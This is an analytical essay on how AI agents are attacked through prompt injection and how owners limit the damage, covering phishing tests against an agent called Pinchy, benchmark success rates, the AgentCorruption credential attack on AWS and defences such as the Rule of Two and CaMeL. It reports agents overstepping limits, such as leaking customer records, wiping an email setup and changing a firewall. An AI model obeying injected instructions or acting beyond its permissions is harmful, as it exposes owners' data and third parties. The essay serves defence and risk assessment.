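A clean record doesn't show that the chance of success is zero. Suppose that each email had the same chance *p* of getting the secrets, and that the emails were independent, meaning that one email's failure had no bearing on whether the next would work. The chance that all 6,000 would fail is then:

**(1 − *p*)^6,000**

If *p* is 0.05 per cent, this comes to about 5 per cent. With any higher *p*, a clean record would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 0.05 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. For any long run without a success, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer. Here, 3 ÷ 6,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent.

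The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to five in 10,000 attempts. The true rate could be far lower, but 6,000 emails are too few to show that.

The emails were not really independent. If Fiu recognised the idea behind one person's 20 variations, it would probably reject all 20, so together they provide little more evidence than one. Counting each of the 2,000 people as a single attempt raises the upper bound to 0.15 per cent. If the 6,000 emails contained only 300 different ideas, an illustrative number, the bound would be 1 per cent.

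More importantly, the bound applies only to emails like the ones people sent. Irarrázaval found some of them surprisingly sophisticated, but most participants were probably curious amateurs. A professional could test emails on a private copy of the same setup, where the agent does reply, and send only the version that worked.

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a case where this difference mattered. Trajectory Labs ran the 72 hidden-instruction scenarios for Anthropic. All 720 attempts failed against Claude Code in auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with an automatic check, so the shortcut gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4 per cent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack for this target that worked in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. The bound was a reasonable estimate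 for the 72 scenarios, which did not include Rehberger's attack.

### Requests that look like office work

An OpenClaw agent did much worse in a smaller test that imitated ordinary office email. *Phishing for Lobsters*, published in June 2026 by the security company Varonis, describes four attempts at phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain secrets or access. The agent, Pinchy, had a work inbox containing invented passwords, customer records and routine mail. Varonis tested it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, using ordinary work instructions with and without a warning to beware of phishing and verify senders.

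In the first test, someone using the team leader's name and an outside Gmail address claimed there was an emergency and asked for access to a test system. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent back keys and passwords. In the second, a casual message asked for that week's customer list, and Pinchy sent the details of 247 customers. Pinchy failed both tests even with the added warning.

The warning did help against a fake gift card offer. Without the warning, Pinchy opened the fraudulent page and entered made-up login details before it recognised the trick. With it, Pinchy refused immediately. In the fourth test, a malicious app asked for access to a Google account. Pinchy checked where the request led and stopped before granting access, with or without the warning.

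Pinchy recognised the most technical deception but fell for two plain requests. Ash had similarly refused disguised instructions but given a stranger its owner's emails. Varonis attributes this to agents lacking a colleague's sense of what is normal, such as who usually asks for passwords and when.

The two agents also faced different problems. Fiu's rule had no exceptions, since no email could justify revealing the secrets file. A real team leader might have a good reason to ask Pinchy for a password, so Pinchy had to establish who was asking. Most agents that do useful office work are in Pinchy's position. However, Varonis didn't test Opus 4.6 and doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so its results show that such failures happen, but not how often.

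The choice of model already made a large difference when the developer Lucas Valbuena tested OpenClaw with the security tool ZeroLeaks in early 2026. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reports scores of 39 out of 100 with Claude Opus 4.5, 4 with Codex 5.1 Max and 2 with Gemini 3 Pro. With Gemini 3 Pro, 91 per cent of the injections succeeded. The scores also reflect how easily an attacker could extract the agent's standing instructions, which is usually less serious than stealing a password.

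A better model can't fix every weakness. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. One attack involved poisoned memory. Another, found by Manifold Security, let any other extension in the user's browser start tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including reading the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude's extension required a click but didn't check that it came from the user. The model received what looked like a request from its own user, so even perfect resistance to hostile emails would not have helped.

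### One attempt or many

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker was allowed. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 operating a computer with every safeguard switched on. According to a post on DEV Community, automated attacks succeeded 8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 50 per cent with unlimited attempts.

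If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

With *p* at 8 per cent, the formula predicts a success rate above 50 per cent by the ninth attempt and above 98 per cent by the fiftieth. The measured rate reached only 50 per cent, even with unlimited attempts. Apparently, some scenarios were easy to break with enough attempts, while others could not be broken at all. A rate for one attempt therefore understates the risk from a persistent attacker, but the formula can overstate it.

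Companies and outside testers have since published results for newer models, many of them from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that holds public contests in attacking AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the benchmark's latest version, which has 37 scenarios in which agents write code, use tools or operate a computer. Gray Swan took its 1,804 attacks from the contests, choosing ones that had worked on several models. The attacks are designed to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or spend money.

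The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results on this benchmark for two earlier models. Digital Applied (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on coding agents in which the attacker adapts after each failure. The security company PromptArmor ran its own test, *FrontierBreach*, on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. An attack counts as successful if it causes serious harm, such as stealing data or installing ransomware.

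| Model | Task | Attempts | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Operating a computer | 1 | 8% | DEV Community |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Operating a computer | Unlimited | 50% | DEV Community |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
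| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks | 5 | 2.4% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | Office tasks | 5 | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks | 5 | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Office tasks | 5 | 50.0% | PromptArmor |
| Grok 4.5 | Office tasks | 5 | 91.4% | PromptArmor |

The fairest comparisons are between models in the same test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. In coding, they succeeded one fifth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model on Gray Swan's benchmark.

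A figure reported with a number of attempts can still be ambiguous. If 0.41 per cent is the success rate for each attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Fable 5 is far more resistant if the figure is instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect injections matter most for an agent that reads email and web pages. These figures don't show that GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Opus 5, because the tests were different. Google's model card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates, as VentureBeat reported in early 2026.

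### Why the tests disagree

In Anthropic's results, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios where it used a web browser, according to The Decoder, and 2.0 per cent of attacks succeeded on Gray Swan's benchmark. In PromptArmor's test, 10.0 per cent of attacks on the same model succeeded.

Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells the model, while PromptArmor sells security and advertises that its benchmark achieves the highest success rates against leading models. The gap also has technical causes. PromptArmor's tasks were long and built around attack methods its own researchers had discovered, and Anthropic's tests of its newer models include some of its additional safeguards. Both sets of results may be accurate for the attacks and software they covered.

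The order of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra in PromptArmor's ranking could easily be wrong, because the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap between those two models and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance. Newer models usually resisted attacks better, and attacks on Grok 4.7 succeeded 33.3 per cent of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was an exception, with attacks succeeding 50.0 per cent of the time, compared with 31.4 per cent for Kimi K3.

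Fixed tests also become easier as developers train against known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built its automated attacker partly because its latest models had reached the top of the common robustness tests. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, models that contestants had targeted directly tend to do worse on Gray Swan's benchmark, because many of the attacks exploit those models' particular weaknesses. Anthropic therefore leaves them out of its comparison. That makes the comparison fairer, but an attacker can still target the exact model an owner uses.

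### Hidden instructions on the public web

An agent's risk depends as much on how often it encounters attacks as on how well it resists them. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. By comparison, about one Moltbook post in 70 was malicious, though not all of those posts targeted agents.

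Website owners had planted most of the injections themselves, and 87 per cent were invisible to human visitors. More than half were meant to make an AI produce nonsense or otherwise disrupt its work. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, for instance by getting any AI to include a particular word in its reply. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets or other private data.

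The researchers tested 13 models by asking them to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was 4.2 per cent for small models and 0.6 per cent for commercial models such as GPT.

Small models followed 8 per cent of the injections when software stripped the page down to plain text, probably because the text no longer showed that the instruction had been hidden. The models rarely obeyed instructions in the raw page, but in about a quarter of those trials they failed to produce a usable summary, often because the page was too long. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

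These figures probably understate the danger from a skilled attacker. The search found mostly blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, which developers have trained models to resist for years. It could have missed injections that were worded more subtly, written in other languages or shown only to AI visitors. The models also had no tools, so the trials measured bad summaries rather than harmful actions. Injections may also have become more common since the search. Khodayari and colleagues report that Google found 32 per cent more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025.

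An agent that reads ordinary web pages will therefore rarely encounter an injection, and it will usually do little harm. But an attacker who knows an agent's email address can send it an injection directly.

### When a low rate is still too high

The best models have become harder to manipulate. Someone who uses a model like this to summarise public newsletters can expect most hidden instructions to fail, and the rare one that works would do little damage.

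The same rate could be unacceptable for an agent that holds a company's passwords. In PromptArmor's test, about one in 40 attacks succeeded even against Gemini 4 Carbon, and a single success could expose everything the agent can reach. Owners also tend to be more willing to grant access to agents that resist attacks better, so each failure can do more damage even as failures become rarer.

An attacker can also send the same email to many agents. If attempts are independent, Fiu's record is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.05 per cent. At that rate, an email sent to 100,000 agents would compromise about 50. Agents that share a model may not fail independently, so the email could instead compromise none or thousands.

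Irarrázaval is "considerably more optimistic" after the challenge but still wouldn't trust an agent with arbitrary permissions. Both views fit the evidence, because Fiu's record concerns how often attacks succeed, while the amount an owner loses in a successful attack depends on the agent's permissions.

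## Limits placed around the model

A deceived agent can do only what the software around it permits, so owners and developers can limit the damage without making the model harder to fool. They can restrict what the agent reads, what it can access and which actions need a person's approval. Each limit makes the agent less useful in some way, and none stops every attack.

A single limit is rarely enough, as Xu and Chen (2026) explain in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*. An attack enters through the text the model reads, causes the agent to act, may persist in stored files and can then reach other systems. Many published defences cover only one of these stages.

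### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest of these limits to state. It concerns three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means having a lasting effect, such as deleting a file or paying a bill.

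Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three and cannot continue in a new session with an empty context, the agent needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which reads new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam message could get it to forward the inbox to a stranger. Its designer can remove any one of them, as with the lethal trifecta. Without A, the assistant processes only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, though an attacker who takes over a friend's account can still reach it. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real mail. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients,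 or the owner checks each draft before it is sent. Most people would probably choose this last version.

A Moltbook agent on its owner's everyday computer also has all three properties. It reads strangers' posts (A), can reach the owner's files and keys (B), and can publish posts and run commands (C). It also wakes on a timer when nobody is supervising it. Without A, it would have no reason to join Moltbook. Without C, it could still read the site and report to its owner, but the designer would also have to stop it from opening links, since an outgoing web request can carry data. The most practical choice is to remove B by running the agent on a separate machine that holds no personal files and no passwords except its Moltbook login. A successful attacker could then make it post nonsense or run up a bill for the model, but could not read the owner's mail.

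A rule that limits what an agent may do "in one session" can fail if the agent has a lasting memory. Suppose an OpenClaw agent reads Moltbook in one session and handles private mail in the next. Each session might seem to comply, but if the agent copied a stranger's request into its task list during the first, the second begins with untrusted text already in its context. A new session is clean only if the earlier one could not write to the files that the new one loads.

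Meta allows an agent to make a one-way change to its properties during a session. The agent can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate, and only then gain access to internal systems. Any hostile text is still in the context, but the model can no longer send out what it finds.

### Is any pair of properties safe?

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's original diagram, which labelled every overlap of two properties "Safe" and the overlap of all three "Danger". Simon Willison, who had welcomed the rule, objected that an agent can do harm with only A and C. For example, the Moltbook agent on its empty machine could still send spam or pass a self-spreading instruction to agents whose owners had been less careful.

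A member of Meta's team replied that B covers any system that matters, not just private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The rule holds under that reading, but designers now have to decide which systems matter, and to whom. When an OpenClaw agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, the stranger bore the loss, and the agent's owner would hardly have called the booking site sensitive.

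An agent that can access sensitive systems or private data (B) and change state or communicate externally (C) can do harm without reading any hostile text. One agent changed a firewall during a routine diagnosis and made the machine unreachable. Meta acknowledges that its Agents Rule of Two does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule is best used to reject designs that combine B and C with untrusted input (A) and have no supervision. Designs that pass still need other limits.

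### CaMeL: a plan made before the reading

The Rule of Two takes an ability away from an agent for a whole session. CaMeL lets an agent read untrusted text, use private data and send messages in the same task, but keeps the untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023.

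One of their examples is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's email address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model receives the owner's request and a list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and emails it to the address.
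2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches the notes, it passes them to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the two values.
3. The software labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from several values inherits the restrictions on all of them.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids the action, the software stops or asks the owner.

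Suppose that someone who can edit the notes adds a request to forward the whole folder to an outside address. The request may mislead the second model, but that model has no way to forward anything. The planning model never receives the request, and the plan was complete before the notes were opened, so the attacker cannot add a step to it.

The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with another one. The program would run as planned and send the document to the wrong person. Labels are meant to prevent this. If the policy allows a document to go only to people who already have permission to read it, the software stops when the new address doesn't belong to one of them. Like Hardy's proposal for the compiler at Tymshare, this ties authority to a particular item, and a program enforces it without judging whose request sounds legitimate.

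### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo tests agents on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the material they read contains injections. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with what Debenedetti and colleagues call provable security (the first version of their paper reported 67 per cent), compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, so each task cost more to run.

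"Provable" describes what the software enforces, assuming it has no bugs and someone has written the right policies. An injection cannot add steps to the plan or send labelled data where a policy forbids it, but it can still make the second model return a false summary. An attacker may also learn something from a side channel, such as the number of requests the program makes to a website, if that number depends on private data. A policy that is too strict makes the software question the owner often, which brings back the weaknesses of human approval.

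The design handles some useful requests badly. If an owner asks an assistant to do the jobs listed in a colleague's email, the planning model cannot write the program because it is not allowed to read the email. A Moltbook agent would also lose most of its spontaneity. It could follow a plan to read posts, draft replies and publish them, with a policy keeping private data out of the replies, but it could not decide to install a skill that a post recommended. An attacker might still influence the wording of a reply, so a post that asked readers to repeat it could continue to spread.

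Later designs can handle a wider range of tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, presents FIDES, a system that tracks how trustworthy the planning model's context is. FIDES can also keep untrusted text out of that context and give the planner only a restricted fact about it, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. An attacker can still make that answer false but cannot use it to pass an instruction to the planner.

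An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is harder to protect, because each click normally depends on what appeared after the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Mullins and colleagues had the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for the situations it might meet. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop work, their design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. A fixed plan therefore reduces performance much more on screen work than on the more predictable tasks in AgentDojo. An attacker can also still change what appears on the screen to make the agent follow a legitimate branch of the plan at the wrong moment.

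### Sandboxes and credentials

OpenClaw users recommend more modest measures to each other than rebuilding the agent around a planning model, which most owners will not do. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 suggestions from Reddit comments about OpenClaw's security and grouped them into seven strategies: minimal access, isolation, monitoring, checking add-ons, careful handling of credentials, human approval and network restrictions. Nobody measured how well the advice worked.

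A sandbox protects the owner's machine. If it contains only one project folder, a malicious program inside it can damage that folder but cannot search the rest of the disk. Irregular recommends short-lived sandboxes, because deleting the environment after each task also deletes any secrets or altered instructions left inside. OpenClaw's sandbox ended the AgentWorm cycle this way. Sandboxing is less convenient for the owner, since someone has to decide which files to let in and which changes to keep.

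A sandbox gives much less protection to accounts outside the machine. Even a perfectly sandboxed agent can empty a mailbox if it has the password. Sandboxes can also have flaws. OpenClaw's documentation, quoted in Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, calls its sandbox "not a perfect security boundary", though it says the sandbox limits access to files and programs. Sophos also describes nono, a tool that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory and has the operating system enforce a list of permitted resources, which the model cannot override. The tool is better suited to developers working on their own machines than to agents that run remotely for weeks.

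Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do to those outside accounts. If a token only allows reading a calendar, an attacker who persuades the agent to send email with it will fail. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Somebody published the unauthorised Cline release with a token that the company believed it had revoked six days earlier. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. Expiry doesn't stop an agent from misusing a token while it is valid. An unattended agent also needs a service to issue new tokens, and the owner has to protect that service too.

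### Signed skills and permission manifests

A signature on a skill lets software confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. It would stop an attacker from replacing a trusted author's skill with a malicious copy or, if users check the name, from passing off a copy as the original, but a dishonest author could still sign a malicious skill. Someone therefore has to review which authors deserve trust, and much of that burden falls on small developers. Irregular also points out that an agent can behave harmfully even when every installed tool is genuine, because posts and documents can still mislead it and several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one.

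A permission manifest lists what a skill may use. Irregular's example is a weather skill that may contact one weather service and may not write files. If a post on Moltbook leads the agent to attempt something else through that skill, the platform blocks and records the attempt. The platform may end the session after repeated or serious violations, and should then release or hand over unfinished tasks.

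This would have stopped the weather tool on ClawHub that sent its users' keys to an outside address, provided that the software also enforced the manifest on the skill's written instructions. That is hard to do because those instructions can direct the model to use the general command line. The software must then either trace each command to the skill that led to it or restrict every command while the skill is active. Manifests also cannot separate permitted actions that serve the owner from those that do not. The financial adviser skill that recommended products for a commission needed to read its author's website and give recommendations, both of which were within its stated purpose.

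### One deceived agent in an Amazon account

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running companies' agents, shows how these limits depend on one another. It gives each agent its own small virtual machine and temporary credentials. On 8 October 2026, Zenity disclosed an attack it named AgentCorruption, in which a single chat message to one publicly reachable agent could let an attacker reach every AgentCore agent in the same account and region.

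In Amazon's cloud, a role is a set of permissions that a program receives through credentials. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests, and got it to disclose the credentials for its role. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this role, Amazon's default, let the researchers download other agents' code, read those agents' private conversations, call internal agents that were never meant to be public, and collect keys for connected services.

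The virtual machine did not contain the attack, because the credentials also worked from outside it. Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, notes that the researchers carried out the later steps from their own computer, without using the deceived agent again. An approval prompt or a permission manifest in that agent's software could therefore have stopped the attack only while the agent was being used to steal the credentials. The stolen credentials would have expired within hours, but the researchers had used them to write instructions into other agents' long-term memory, and those instructions would have remained.

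A narrow role would have confined the damage to the first agent and made the Rule of Two easier to apply. A developer assessing a public chatbot that fetches web pages might see untrusted input and outside communication but miss the third property, sensitive access, which the default role granted automatically.

### Amazon's response

Zenity reported the access to credentials to Amazon on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February Amazon made the credentials harder to obtain on newly deployed agents. In April it closed the first report as "informative". The default role was unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September Amazon had removed the permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets, though Zenity does not know exactly when.

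Amazon does not accept that this was a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson called the findings "expected and documented behavior". Amazon says nobody can reach another customer's account this way without explicit authorisation. It advises customers to grant as few permissions as possible and to give an agent no more power than its users have.

Amazon is right that its documentation warned about the credentials, and customers could have written a narrower role. Its advice is also sound: strangers can use a public chatbot, so by Amazon's own standard the chatbot's role should include nothing that the company running it would refuse a stranger. The default role, which Amazon wrote, did not meet that standard. OpenClaw's developers took a similar position when they called running commands without approval an intended part of the user experience, and in both cases the default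 settings carried the documented risk.

Zenity, which sells security for agents, demonstrated the attack on an agent it had built, not on a customer's. Two other findings support its account of the platform. Unit 42 separately found that AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically created an overly broad role that could let an attacker read conversations from other agents' memory. SecureW2's summary of that research, *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, describes the permissions as covering the whole account. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that flaws in AgentCore's developer kit could let attackers run commands in a sandbox and reach credentials. It is safer to choose a sandbox's credentials on the assumption that an attacker may obtain any of them.

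Amazon previewed separate identities for each agent, spending limits, and checks on agents' actions against fixed rules at its Las Vegas conference around the beginning of December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. Separate identities should make it easier to write roles with narrow permissions, but a customer or a default setting still has to restrict those permissions.

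### When human approval works

Human approval can stop an action that every technical rule permits. An owner can notice that a payment is for the wrong thing even when the agent has a valid card and the shop is on the approved list. This only works if the request for approval reaches the owner. Ash asked for confirmation before it wiped its email setup, but it asked the person who wanted the secret deleted rather than its owner.

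People also need to be able to judge the request. An office worker can assess "Send these 247 customer records to this Gmail address?" but not the consequences of a long shell command. The approval should cover exactly what the person saw, such as the final text of an email and its recipient, so that an agent cannot change either afterwards. Requests must also be rare enough that people keep reading them.

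When an agent asks for approval frequently, its owner gets into the habit of saying yes because almost every request is harmless. If an agent asks 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the owner will see a harmful request after 50 days on average, having correctly approved thousands of harmless ones.

The best evidence of this habit is still Anthropic's study of permission prompts, in which the testers let through 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check let through 11 per cent. If their errors were independent, about 9.5 per cent of dangerous commands (0.11 × 0.864) would get past both. Adding a person to the automated check would then stop only one or two more dangerous commands in every hundred, though the benefit could be larger in real work.

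Security specialists have reached similar conclusions from experience, though their opinions are weaker evidence than the experiment. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human-in-the-loop oversight broken because "Humans are not terribly consistent". TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds the problem of scale, since companies expect to run thousands of agents.

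Meta concedes that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that asking for approval can be disruptive or ineffective when an agent works in the background. It is studying the use of other AI systems as supervisors. Such a supervisor would be more independent if it received only the owner's request and the proposed action, because it would not be exposed to a hostile web page that had deceived the agent. However, it would sometimes block good actions because it lacked context. For a heartbeat agent, the realistic arrangement is to let it do reversible work alone and hold a short list of payments, deletions and messages to new recipients for the owner to approve later.

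### Which official responses are binding

China restricted the use of OpenClaw in state bodies and banks in March 2026. Those institutions must comply, but private owners can still run the program. This is the bluntest of the limits described here, because keeping the agent out of a bank prevents it from doing useful work there as well as from leaking records. A rule aimed at one program also needs updating whenever a similar one becomes popular.

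The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent security and identity. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. They can still matter a great deal, because a large customer can refuse to buy an agent that does not meet them.

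The guidance on agents that six national cyber agencies issued in 2026 is also advice. AIMS is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to SecureW2, it gives each agent one identifier bound to it and limits its authority to what that agent may do. AgentCore's default roles did the opposite. Nobody has to follow AIMS while it is a draft, and it can change or lapse.

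Existing laws bind organisations that use agents, whatever happens to these standards. If a company in the European Union had been running Pinchy when it emailed 247 real customers' details to a stranger, data protection law would normally have required the company to report the breach to a regulator within 72 hours of discovering it.
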